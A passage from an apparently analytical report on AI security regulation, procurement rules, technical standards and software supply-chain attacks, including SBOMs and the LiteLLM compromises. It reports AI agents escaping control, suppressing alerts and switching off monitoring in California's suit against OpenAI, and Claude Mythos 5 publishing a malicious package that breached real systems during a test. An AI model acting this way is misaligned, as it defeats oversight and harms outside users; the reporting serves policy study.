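California and New York considered requiring audits but dropped the requirement. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists audits starting in 2030 among the requirements removed from SB 53 in response to opposition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final New York law also omits the audit requirement in earlier drafts.

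A developer may not have to report the theft of a model's weights. In all three states, accessing, copying or modifying weights without authorisation is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Copying a complete model and keeping it for later use would not meet this part of the definition, nor would altering the weights so that the model gave bad financial advice. By contrast, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report severe incidents whether or not anyone has been hurt.

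The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, whereas the EU's maximum is at least 3 percent. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty.

New York's law could become more useful over time because a new office in the Department of Financial Services can issue rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements. The Act mentions additional reports and publications, so the office could perhaps require developers to report on the software and hardware that run their models, but it probably could not impose new safeguards.

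### Federal attempts to displace state law

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to replace state AI laws with a single national policy. It created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. An executive order cannot repeal state laws. Congress can override them, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

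The Justice Department has gone to court over Colorado's AI law, which concerns automated decisions about consumers, not model security. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, and the department asked to join the case on 24 April, according to a May briefing by Faegre Drinker (2026). xAI argues, among other things, that Colorado is regulating development in other states. A developer could make a similar argument against the frontier-model laws. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and MultiState suggests that this limit may help the law survive a challenge.

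California and New York can also let developers meet their state incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois can accept a federal rule in place of its whole Act, but only if that rule also requires independent audits.

A second executive order, of 2 June 2026, addresses the cybersecurity threats that advanced models create. According to a June briefing by Faegre Drinker (2026), it provides for a clearinghouse in which government and industry look for software flaws and fix them, and a framework for developers of certain frontier models. The clearinghouse could improve some of the packages that AI systems depend on. The framework is voluntary, so agencies cannot use it to penalise a developer with poor security.

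### How a purchasing condition binds a supplier

A federal agency can refuse to buy from a supplier that rejects its terms. For example, the three state laws do not apply to a small company that sells an inference engine but trains no models. If the company sells the engine to a federal agency, the contract can still require it to list the engine's components, fix vulnerabilities by a deadline and report break-ins.

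Some contracts also contain flow-down clauses, which require a supplier to impose the same terms on its own suppliers. Through successive contracts, these clauses could extend a duty to a chipmaker, but not to the volunteers who maintain open-source packages without a contract.

If the supplier breaks its promise, the agency can withhold payment, end the contract or try to exclude the company from future ones. A company that knowingly gives false assurances can also be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. On a large contract, the total could be far more than the $1 million in the state laws.

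The effect of purchasing conditions depends on the buyer's bargaining power. The federal government buys enough to change how suppliers work, but only a few companies sell the most capable models, so an agency that needs one may have to accept weaker terms. States can set purchasing conditions too. Trump's December 2025 executive order called for federal legislation to override state AI laws, but exempted states' rules for their own purchase and use of AI.

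### Software attestations since January 2026

In 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies are run, told agencies to obtain a signed attestation from their software suppliers. This attestation is a company's written declaration and is unrelated to hardware attestation. In the standard form, the supplier declared that it built its software in secure environments and made a good-faith effort to secure third-party components. OMB's definition of software included firmware and cloud services, so the rule could apply to both a chip's firmware and an inference engine.

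OMB withdrew this government-wide requirement in January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05, calling the old process burdensome. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs, based on the risk. It can keep using the form and can require suppliers to provide an SBOM on request. It must also consider hardware security, which OMB thought the earlier policy had neglected.

The change gives agencies more freedom but makes protection less consistent across agencies. One agency might demand a full list of the software packages behind a chatbot, while another buys the same service relying only on the supplier's assurances. Companies could usually sign the old form without an outside inspection, so it was not a strong guarantee. But it set the same minimum for every agency and gave the government a specific statement to use against a supplier that had lied.

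### Cloud authorisation

Cloud services that hold federal data generally need authorisation from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). In the traditional process, an independent assessor tests the service against a set of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At the moderate and high levels, these controls include detecting unauthorised changes to software and firmware, and managing supply-chain risks. FedRAMP therefore covers integrity as well as confidentiality, and it applies to the servers that run a model.

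In August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritising AI chat services for federal employees' everyday work. Agencies can also use Claude through authorised services on Amazon's and Google's clouds. A FedRAMP assessor examines the cloud service and its controls, but FedRAMP has no specific test for whether a model's answers are genuine. A faulty sampler could pass every integrity check if it was the version the operator meant to install, as happened when Anthropic's own servers gave corrupted answers in 2025.

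The retailer is not a federal agency and cannot rely on the government's contract. It may still benefit if the cloud operator uses the same software and procedures for all its customers, but operators often run government services in separate data centres.

### Defence contracts

Most security clauses in defence contracts protect the government's information. A contractor that holds sensitive but unclassified defence data must follow a NIST standard, report cyber incidents within 72 hours and pass these terms on to subcontractors that handle the data. In November 2025, the Department of Defense began phasing in a certification programme to check compliance. These rules protect a model's weights only if the weights count as defence data or are stored on the same systems as that data.

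Congress took a broader approach in Section 1513 of the annual defence act of December 2025, instructing the defence department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover supply-chain risks, tampering, data poisoning, model theft and insider threats. It is for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI, so it could bind a cloud operator as well as a model provider. It comes closer than any of the state laws to protecting both a model's weights and its output.

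Section 1513 requires the department to design the framework and write it into its contracts, but does not bind suppliers directly. Congress asked for a progress report by June 2026. The contract terms will determine how much of the drivers, firmware and serving software the rules cover.

From December 2027, another federal law will bar agencies from buying electronic products and services that contain chips from certain Chinese manufacturers. The law addresses where a chip comes from, but a chip from an approved manufacturer could still run altered firmware. None of these purchasing rules deals specifically with random numbers.

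### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents in which its AI agents escaped control. The cover page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two state laws that were not written with AI in mind, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that the first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and the second protects rights that a whole community shares.

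Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment, and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face hack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. In one attack, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Bonta also says that agents had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

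The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes a newsletter in which Bonta wrote that OpenAI had "failed to keep its models secure". He mainly means that the company failed to contain them. The complaint's opening allegations are about harm to outsiders, not stolen weights or altered answers. But administrator access would help an attacker steal weights or alter answers too, so better isolation and monitoring would help prevent all three.

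OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with Bonta's office. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) carries a similar statement. His point about other laboratories may matter in deciding what precautions are reasonable, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own testing.

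The deception claim is probably the easier one to apply to other parts of the infrastructure. If a provider falsely advertised that it verified all its serving software, a state could sue on similar grounds. But the claim requires a misleading statement, so a company that said nothing about its packages or firmware would be harder to sue this way. SB 53 gives states more statements on which to base a claim, because it requires large developers to publish how they protect their weights. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those included its published SB 53 plan, the same conduct could also violate SB 53.

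Public nuisance does not require a false promise, so it could impose a more general duty, but it is also less predictable. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against former makers of lead paint, who had promoted it for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's highest court took a narrower view in 2021 and threw out a nuisance judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson. Bonta repeatedly stresses in his complaint what OpenAI knew, which fits the lead-paint case. By the same reasoning, a company that unknowingly installed a poisoned package would have a better defence than one that had ignored warnings about it.

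Bonta is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000, but it could instead count every customer who was misled, which could make the total much larger. The orders may matter more than the penalties because a judge could require specific safeguards that SB 53 leaves to the developer, although the orders would bind only OpenAI.

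OpenAI already had some security duties to California. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, it signed binding commitments that included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites POLITICO. The state had leverage because OpenAI needed its approval, much as a government buyer has leverage over a company that wants a contract.

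Four advocacy groups are trying to apply the Unfair Competition Law more widely. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as well as OpenAI, and cites incidents such as an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show under California law that they lost money or property through the practice they are challenging.

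## What do technical standards and codes ask that these laws leave out?

EU and US laws mostly let companies choose their own safeguards. Most technical standards and codes are voluntary, but they are more specific, particularly about suppliers. They cover checking where a model file came from, confirming that nobody has altered it, and putting security terms into contracts. They contain much less about chips and serving software, and almost nothing about random numbers.

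### Checking a model file before using it

The most detailed advice on model files comes from NIST, the US standards institute. Its *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is for companies that develop models, build them into software or buy that software. This profile, SP 800-218A, supplements version 1.1 of NIST's general framework for secure software development.

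A company should verify the integrity, provenance (origin and history) and security of any models, datasets and configuration parameters it acquires before using them. It should also scan acquired models for malicious content. An auditor can test much of this, for example by checking whether a file matches its published hash.

The profile gives each task a priority, and some of the ratings are odd. It rates checking acquired components as high priority but publishing a model's hash or digital signature as only medium, even though a buyer cannot check a hash that the developer never released. It rates choosing a safer file format as low priority, and only something to "consider", despite the danger of formats such as pickle.

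Checking a hash would not have exposed the backdoor in the LiteLLM release, because the release was a new version and a hash taken from it would have matched the poisoned file. A scan for malicious content would have had a better chance of finding the backdoor.

Booth and colleagues cover tampering more fully than the EU Code's Commitment 6. They advise developers to protect both weights and configuration parameters from unauthorised changes and to monitor them continuously. But their profile excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems. If a company building its software installs a poisoned package that replaces an image model's noise generator, the advice on third-party components could apply. The profile does not apply if an attacker makes the same change on a live server.

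The UK government's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, published in January 2025, also covers deployment and maintenance. The European standards body ETSI used it as the basis for a technical specification with 13 principles and 72 trackable items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. ETSI adopted the current version, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as European standard EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. The standard also draws on earlier guidelines from British and American security agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

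The UK code and the ETSI standard require developers to release hashes for the model components they share. System operators, the companies that deploy a model in their own infrastructure, must repeat evaluations on any released model they intend to use. If they choose a poorly documented or poorly secured component, they must record their reasons. An auditor can check for all three of these measures. But repeating an evaluation may not reveal subtle tampering, just as Anthropic's evaluations did not detect its 2025 faults.

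Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, published in May 2024 by the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, is looser on this point. It suggests downloading open models from reputable platforms to reduce the risk of tampering. An auditor would have trouble testing whether a platform is reputable, and Hugging Face would surely qualify despite the July 2026 break-in.

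### Suppliers and contracts

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) has a profile for generative AI, known as AI 600-1, that covers 12 risks. One of them is the use of third-party datasets, models and software libraries that nobody has properly vetted. The suggested actions for organisations include:

- writing security requirements into supplier contracts
- checking vendors against databases of incidents and vulnerabilities
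- asking vendors to report serious incidents
- rehearsing what to do if a third-party system fails.

The profile also mentions requesting an SBOM from suppliers but does not specify what the SBOM should contain. The G7 countries have worked on that separately.

An auditor can see whether a contract contains an incident clause, but it is harder to judge whether a company has assessed a supplier well. The action that covers hardware is especially vague. It calls for testing for "software and hardware vulnerabilities" in the value chain, in a list that also includes labour practices and geopolitical alignment, but gives no method. The profile may give infrastructure little attention because its working group concentrated on governance, content provenance, testing before release and incident disclosure.

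NIST is also adapting its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and protection against attacks that use AI. Supply-chain risk is one of six categories in its governance section, and the draft gives each recommendation one of three priority levels, according to Inside Privacy. Farmer and Abutouq, who analysed the draft for the law firm Wilson Elser, note that it extends supplier checks to the provenance and integrity of data.

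The general framework already includes assessing the authenticity and integrity of hardware and software before acquiring and using them, which is broad enough to cover a server's firmware and an inference engine. But it leaves the method to the organisation, so two companies could meet it with very different checks.

Other agencies give similar advice. TechInformed reports that the guidance from the US National Security Agency and its allies recommends requiring suppliers to provide an SBOM and an AI bill of materials. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) recommends verifying suppliers' software, giving priority to suppliers that perform critical security functions, and setting out shared responsibilities in the contract. Singapore's framework also recommends dividing responsibility in advance, as cloud companies and their customers already do.

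The most detailed list for cloud services is the AI Controls Matrix, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published in July 2025. It has 243 control objectives in 18 domains, including data centre security, supply chain management and model security, and it separates the duties of cloud providers, model providers and application providers. It comes with a questionnaire that customers can send to suppliers, who can publish their answers in the Alliance's public registry. Suppliers assess themselves, so the reliability of the answers depends on the company, but specific answers are easier to check than a general promise of good security.

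### Chips, servers and live services

China's requirements are unusual in addressing chips directly. In February 2024, its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service. It says providers should assess the supply-chain security of the chips, software, tools and computing power behind their systems, especially whether supply will be continuous and stable. It also says chips should preferably support hardware-based secure boot.

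An auditor can test whether a chip supports secure boot and whether the provider has turned it on. Supply continuity is much harder to test. A guaranteed supply of chips lets a provider keep its service running, but it doesn't protect the provider's weights from theft or its outputs from tampering. The clause on supply continuity was presumably a response to US export controls on advanced chips.

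The same document is much more exact about content. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The document sets no comparable test for hardware. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since 1 November 2025. It revised parts of the 2024 text, so the older wording on chips may no longer apply as written.

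ETSI has a separate principle on infrastructure, and the same principle in the UK code covers access controls for models, data and interfaces, separate development environments, and plans for handling incidents. Contracts with cloud operators should support these measures. Operators must also be able to restore a system to a known good state, which would help if an attacker altered weights or settings. The principle does not cover firmware or secure boot.

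The ETSI standard has stronger requirements for live services than for hardware. According to AI News, it requires system operators to analyse their logs for gradual changes in a model's behaviour that could indicate a breach. This is one of the few requirements in these documents that could reveal a modified sampler, because it covers what the model produces, not only who has access to it. The requirement is hard to test, though, because the standard sets no threshold for how large a change operators must detect.

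NIST's planned control overlays could eventually cover servers in more detail. An overlay selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue behind FedRAMP. That catalogue includes checks on firmware and the boot process. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the overlays will address system components such as weights and configuration settings. Those settings could include a sampler's.

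The project has five planned overlays, for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. So far, only the predictive AI overlay has got as far as an annotated outline, which NIST (2026) released for discussion in January. For the developers' overlay, NIST (2025) proposed a mapping between SP 800-53 and the practices in SP 800-218A, "resources pending".

None of these documents specifically covers the random numbers a model uses. NIST has separate standards for random number generators, but neither of its finished AI profiles applies them to a sampler or an image model's starting noise.

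### What could make them binding

The two finished NIST profiles are voluntary outside government. NIST produced both under an executive order by President Biden and did not withdraw them after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A contract can still make them binding, and so could a security plan published under the state laws. Booth and colleagues suggest that a buyer's agreement should name who is responsible for each practice and how each party will show that it complies.

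The overlays may be the easiest to make binding, because federal agencies must already apply controls from SP 800-53. An agency could write an overlay into its own security requirements and then into its contracts.

EN 304 223 is a voluntary European standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards, but that deadline created no duty for companies. Estonia's adopted version, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations, so meeting the standard does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the AI Act. The Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for that purpose.

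The UK has turned part of a voluntary code into law before. In 2018 it published a code with 13 guidelines for the security of internet-connected consumer devices, which ETSI developed into a standard. In April 2024 three of the guidelines, on passwords, reporting of flaws and security updates, became legal requirements. The AI code could follow the same path, but for the device code this took more than five years, and most of its guidelines remained voluntary.

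China's requirements are the closest to law today. GB/T 45654-2025 is formally a recommended standard, but officials use its requirements to judge applications under rules in force since August 2023. Those rules require services offered to the public that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A company that ignored the standard would therefore risk being unable to launch. Singapore's framework has no comparable mechanism.

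### A bank that rents an open-weight model

Suppose a bank wants to summarise customers' letters with Llama, Meta's open-weight model. It rents access from a cloud operator, which stores the weights and runs the inference engine. The bank controls its own program and its contract with the cloud operator, but little else.

| Document | What the bank would check | Could an auditor test it? |
|---|---|---|
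| NIST secure development profile | The model's hash or signature, its origin, and a scan for malicious content | Yes, with access to the file |
| NIST generative AI profile | The supplier's record of incidents, its contract terms and possibly an SBOM | The documents, but not the quality of the assessment |
| NIST draft Cyber AI Profile | The authenticity of software and hardware, and the provenance of data | Partly, because the bank chooses the method |
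| NIST control overlays | Nothing yet for generative AI | No |
| UK code and ETSI standard | An inventory of assets, repeated evaluations, logs and a way to restore a known good state | Mostly |
| China's 2024 requirements | The stability of chip supply, and secure boot | Secure boot only |
| Singapore's framework | The source of the model and the division of responsibility | The contract, but not whether a source is reputable |
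| Cloud Security Alliance matrix | The cloud operator's answers on data centres, suppliers and models | Yes, if an outsider verifies the answers |

China's requirements would be relevant only if the bank offered the service to the public in mainland China. The bank can choose to use any of the other documents wherever it offers the service.

The hash check is simple for a downloaded file but difficult here, because the bank never receives the file. It has to trust the hash the cloud operator reports or obtain the right to inspect the file. Even an honest operator may report a hash that does not match Meta's, because operators often quantize weights or convert them to a different format, which changes the hash. The bank would then need a record linking the converted file to the original, signed by whoever converted it.

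A bank that followed every row would know far more about its supplier than the AI Act or the state laws require. It could still miss an altered sampler or a request sent to the wrong version of the model. Logs might reveal either problem, but only if the summaries changed enough for someone to notice.

The bank may also have binding duties under financial regulation. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks since January 2025 to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Contracts for critical functions must give the bank rights of access and audit. Those rights could let the bank carry out checks that the AI standards only recommend.

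### Are voluntary standards worth having?

Speed is the best argument for voluntary standards. The UK code became a European standard in about eleven months, whereas late standards helped to delay Article 15 of the AI Act. A voluntary standard can also be more detailed, because a company can skip a measure that does not suit its system. For example, SP 800-218A suggests that companies consider preventing all human access to model weights, but a law requiring this of every company would be unworkable for open-weight models.

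Standards bodies can also revise their work as attacks change. In November 2026, NIST published a draft of the new edition of its guide to attacks on machine learning, the third in three years (NIST, 2026). The new edition focuses on AI agents, and the draft is open for comment until 18 December.

But voluntary work can be slow. Comments on the Cyber AI Profile closed in January 2026, and NIST held three further working sessions in April and May. In November, the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The new name follows an executive order of 29 September directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The overlays have moved even more slowly, and that project cannot respond quickly to new attacks while it waits for resources.

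Overlap between the standards also creates extra work. NIST alone has two finished profiles, a draft profile and a set of planned overlays, each organised differently. According to TechInformed, the guidance from the National Security Agency and its allies is not meant to stand alone and refers readers to NIST's guide to attacks. The bank could answer the same question about the origin of its model six times without being asked about the sampler. The Cloud Security Alliance reduces this repetition by mapping its controls to other standards, but the mapping does not add requirements that all the standards lack.

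The most serious weakness of these AI documents is that nobody has to comply with them, and there is little public evidence on how many companies follow any of them. When the UK government consulted on its code in 2024, 80 percent of respondents supported its plan, but this does not show that companies will follow the code.

Experience with older schemes suggests that companies take a standard more seriously when they need it to enter a market. Cyber Essentials, a UK certification for basic security, began in 2014, but only about 3 percent of British businesses reported following it in the government's 2025 survey. Some government contracts require it, but most businesses never bid for one. In China, where registration is compulsory for many public services, 346 generative AI services had registered by the end of March 2025. The Chinese figure counts only registrations and doesn't show whether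 the providers' chips used secure boot.

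## Can the software supply chain be made traceable and trustworthy?

Companies can already trace most of the software behind a model by listing its components, checking that each file is the one its publisher released, and finding out which build system produced it. Trust is harder to establish, because an attacker who takes over a publisher's systems can make a malicious release that passes these checks. This happened in October 2026 to LiteLLM, a package for connecting programs to AI models. Attackers had already compromised LiteLLM in March.

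### How a poisoned component reaches a model server

The simplest way to attack the software supply chain is to upload a package whose name resembles a well-known one. In January 2025 someone uploaded two packages called deepseeek and deepseekai to PyPI, the public repository where most developers get their Python software. They posed as tools for DeepSeek's AI models and stole keys and passwords. Developers downloaded them 222 times before PyPI removed them. Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages like these, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). The site receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, so it depends partly on outside researchers to spot the malicious ones.

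Attackers can reach far more machines by hijacking a package that people already use. They may steal a maintainer's access token or exploit a weakness in the automated process that publishes releases. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware steals tokens from developers who install the latest version of a package, and attackers use those tokens to poison more packages. In May 2026, one such campaign poisoned more than 170 packages on npm, a JavaScript repository, and two on PyPI, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*. One of the PyPI packages was mistralai, which programs use to access models from the French company Mistral.

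A model file can also carry an attack, because formats such as pickle can run code when a program loads them. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that gave an outside computer control of any machine that loaded them. Their creator had compressed the files in an unusual way, and Hugging Face's scanner did not flag them. The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only numbers and a description of them. But *PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) reported that 44.9 percent of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle.

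A newer route of attack starts when a coding assistant recommends a package that does not exist. An attacker who guesses or observes the invented name can register it and wait for someone to install the package. Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models for *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). At least 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open models. Newer models may invent fewer names, but coding agents often install packages themselves, so a person may never see the name.

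### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

In 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real companies during a cybersecurity test by using the name of a nonexistent software package. The test required it to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. According to Sophos, a security company, the model found a document with instructions for developers to install a package that did not exist on PyPI. It then published a malicious package under that name.

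PyPI requires an email address to register, and the model needed a phone number to open an email account. It first looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When this failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It then published three versions of the package, which 15 real systems installed. Anthropic found that one of these systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security vendor's database. The package was reportedly available for only about an hour (AI Incident Database, *Claude Mythos 5*).

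Anthropic disclosed the incident on 30 July 2026. The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation does not fully excuse its actions, because Anthropic later concluded that the model had ignored strong evidence to the contrary. The motive made little difference to PyPI and its users, since a new account with a throwaway address could publish code that strangers' machines ran within an hour.

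### The two attacks on LiteLLM

The March attack began when attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that developers use to scan software for security flaws. Through it they obtained a token that let them publish LiteLLM releases on PyPI. On 24 March they uploaded version 1.82.7 and, soon after, 1.82.8. Both stole cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* treats the attack as a case where the distributed package no longer matched the public source code.

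Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, but download counts overstate the number of victims because one company's automated systems may download a package many times. PyPI reports an exposure of 2 hours and 32 minutes, from the first upload until it blocked the package. Dholakia and Jaff, in *Security Townhall Updates*, give about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the repository and publishes a breakdown of the time.

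LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March and adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones. The October attacker got around these improvements by compromising the people and systems that were allowed to publish.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a mistake five months earlier. On 27 May someone at the company published a settings file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company quickly removed the file but never cancelled the key. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and steal an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers.

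A release normally needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, to publish fixes faster, the company had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker first tried to get a change to the release system approved in the usual way. When that failed, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions, pointed the system at a malicious repository, then started the release as one engineer and approved it as the other.

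Version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM went online at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM had the PyPI release frozen by 13:23 and removed the container images by 14:20. By then users had downloaded the package about 49,000 times, according to an estimate by the security company Wiz reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz said this fitted a pattern in which criminals run AI services at their victims' expense.

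Both attacks primarily breached confidentiality. The attackers took credentials, and there is no public evidence that they copied a model's weights or changed its answers. But malicious code running on a model server could also alter the model's output directly.

### What the G7's SBOM for AI lists

A company that learns of a bad release has to find out quickly whether it is running it. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is meant to answer that question. On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published minimum contents for an SBOM for AI, which extends the list from ordinary software to models, datasets and infrastructure. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries wrote the guidance with the European Commission. It has seven groups of entries, or clusters:

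- Metadata records who made the list, when, and with which tool.
- System-level properties cover the system's components and how data moves between them, including any outside services.
- Models covers each model's name, version, producer, licence and origins, as well as its hash.
- Dataset properties include where the data came from, how sensitive it is, and its hash.
- Infrastructure covers the software and hardware needed to run the system.
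- Security properties include protective measures, certifications and links to known vulnerabilities.
- Key performance indicators include security test results and figures such as uptime.

The model hash lets a user check that a file is the one on the list. It can cover the weights, the model file or other related files, so two producers could hash different things. If it covers only the weights, someone could change the tokenizer or the configuration without changing the hash. An author who cannot access the file, such as the bank that rents Llama, must mark the hash as unknown.

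The infrastructure cluster is the most relevant to model servers. It lists firmware, package managers, third-party libraries, frameworks and runtime environments, so the inference engine, PyTorch and a chip's firmware should all appear. Few laws and standards on AI security name so many of these parts. For hardware, the cluster only links to an existing hardware bill of materials (HBOM), so the entry will be empty if the chipmaker has not produced one.

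The guidance specifies hashes for models and datasets but not for infrastructure software. It relies on companies also following the general SBOM rules, which now include a hash for each component. A company that used only the AI clusters could identify an altered model file but not an altered library.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that the elements are "not mandatory" and that an SBOM for AI is not enough by itself to make the supply chain more secure. Companies also need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

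### What the 2026 minimum elements add

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 other agencies set out the general rules in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published on 29 July 2026. The document replaces a list from 2021 and applies to all software, including AI and cloud services.

Each component now needs a hash, which can reveal a changed file even when its name and version stay the same. The SBOM also needs its author's signature, so that recipients can tell whether anyone has altered it. The 2021 version required only top-level dependencies, which are still the minimum under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but the new version also covers indirect dependencies.

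Another new entry records whether the SBOM was made before, during or after the build, the step that turns source code into a finished program. This would have mattered in March, when the LiteLLM package on PyPI contained malware but the public source code was clean. An SBOM made from the source code would not have reflected the malicious package, while one made from the finished package would at least have described what users were installing.

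A signature does not make an SBOM accurate, since a careless company can sign an incomplete one. CISA's minimum elements do not include checks for accuracy and completeness, but CISA suggests comparing the list with public code repositories or using tools that search finished programs for unlisted components. An SBOM may leave out files that are not code, so a list that follows only the general rules might omit a model's configuration. Like the G7 guidance, the CISA document creates no new legal requirements.

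### An altered library in a serving stack

Suppose a company serves Llama on a rented machine. Requests arrive through LiteLLM, which passes them to vLLM, an open-source inference engine built on PyTorch. A shortened SBOM might look like this, with invented version numbers and hashes:

| Component | Version | Producer | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama weights | 3.1 8B | Meta | 7c1e…04 |
| LiteLLM | 1.95.0 | BerriAI | 3f82…b1 |
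| vLLM | 0.30.0 | vLLM project | 90ab…5e |
| PyTorch | 2.14.0 | PyTorch project | d417…c9 |
| Graphics chip firmware | Unknown | NVIDIA | Unknown |
| Hardware | No HBOM available | NVIDIA and others | None |

A real list would have hundreds of rows in a machine-readable format such as SPDX or CycloneDX. If someone reports a flaw in PyTorch 2.14.0, the company can search the list and know within seconds that this server is affected. The two rows at the bottom are also useful because they show where the company cannot check what it is running.

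Now suppose an attacker takes over the PyTorch project and publishes an altered copy as version 2.14.1. The company's next SBOM will list the new version with its correct hash, and the entry will look normal until someone discovers the attack. The company can then use the SBOM to find the affected servers, but by then the malicious code may have run for hours.

An attacker who breaks into the company's own package store might instead swap the file and keep the name PyTorch 2.14.0. A list in the 2021 style would show no difference. A list with the 2026 elements would include the original file's hash, d417…c9, which the altered file would not match, but someone still has to calculate the file's hash and compare it with a trusted list. If the company generates a new SBOM from the altered file, the new list will record the attacker's hash as if it were correct.

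The hash is even less help if the attacker edits PyTorch after installation. The hash in the SBOM normally covers the downloaded package file, which the installer unpacks into thousands of smaller files. To find the change, the company would need hashes of the installed files and a program that rechecks the files against those hashes on the running server.

In all three cases the hash of the Llama weights stays the same, even though the altered PyTorch could copy the weights out of memory or tamper with the random numbers.

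An SBOM can also make a poisoned component look less dangerous than it is. In this example, vLLM does not depend on LiteLLM, so a dependency diagram would put them on separate branches. But Martin reports, citing Microsoft's analysis, that the October malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. If vLLM and LiteLLM shared a Python installation, starting vLLM would have run the malware too.

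### What a signed model proves

A hash helps only if the user gets it from someone trustworthy. A digital signature solves part of this problem by linking the hash to a signer. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a specification for signing models in 2025. It works in four steps:

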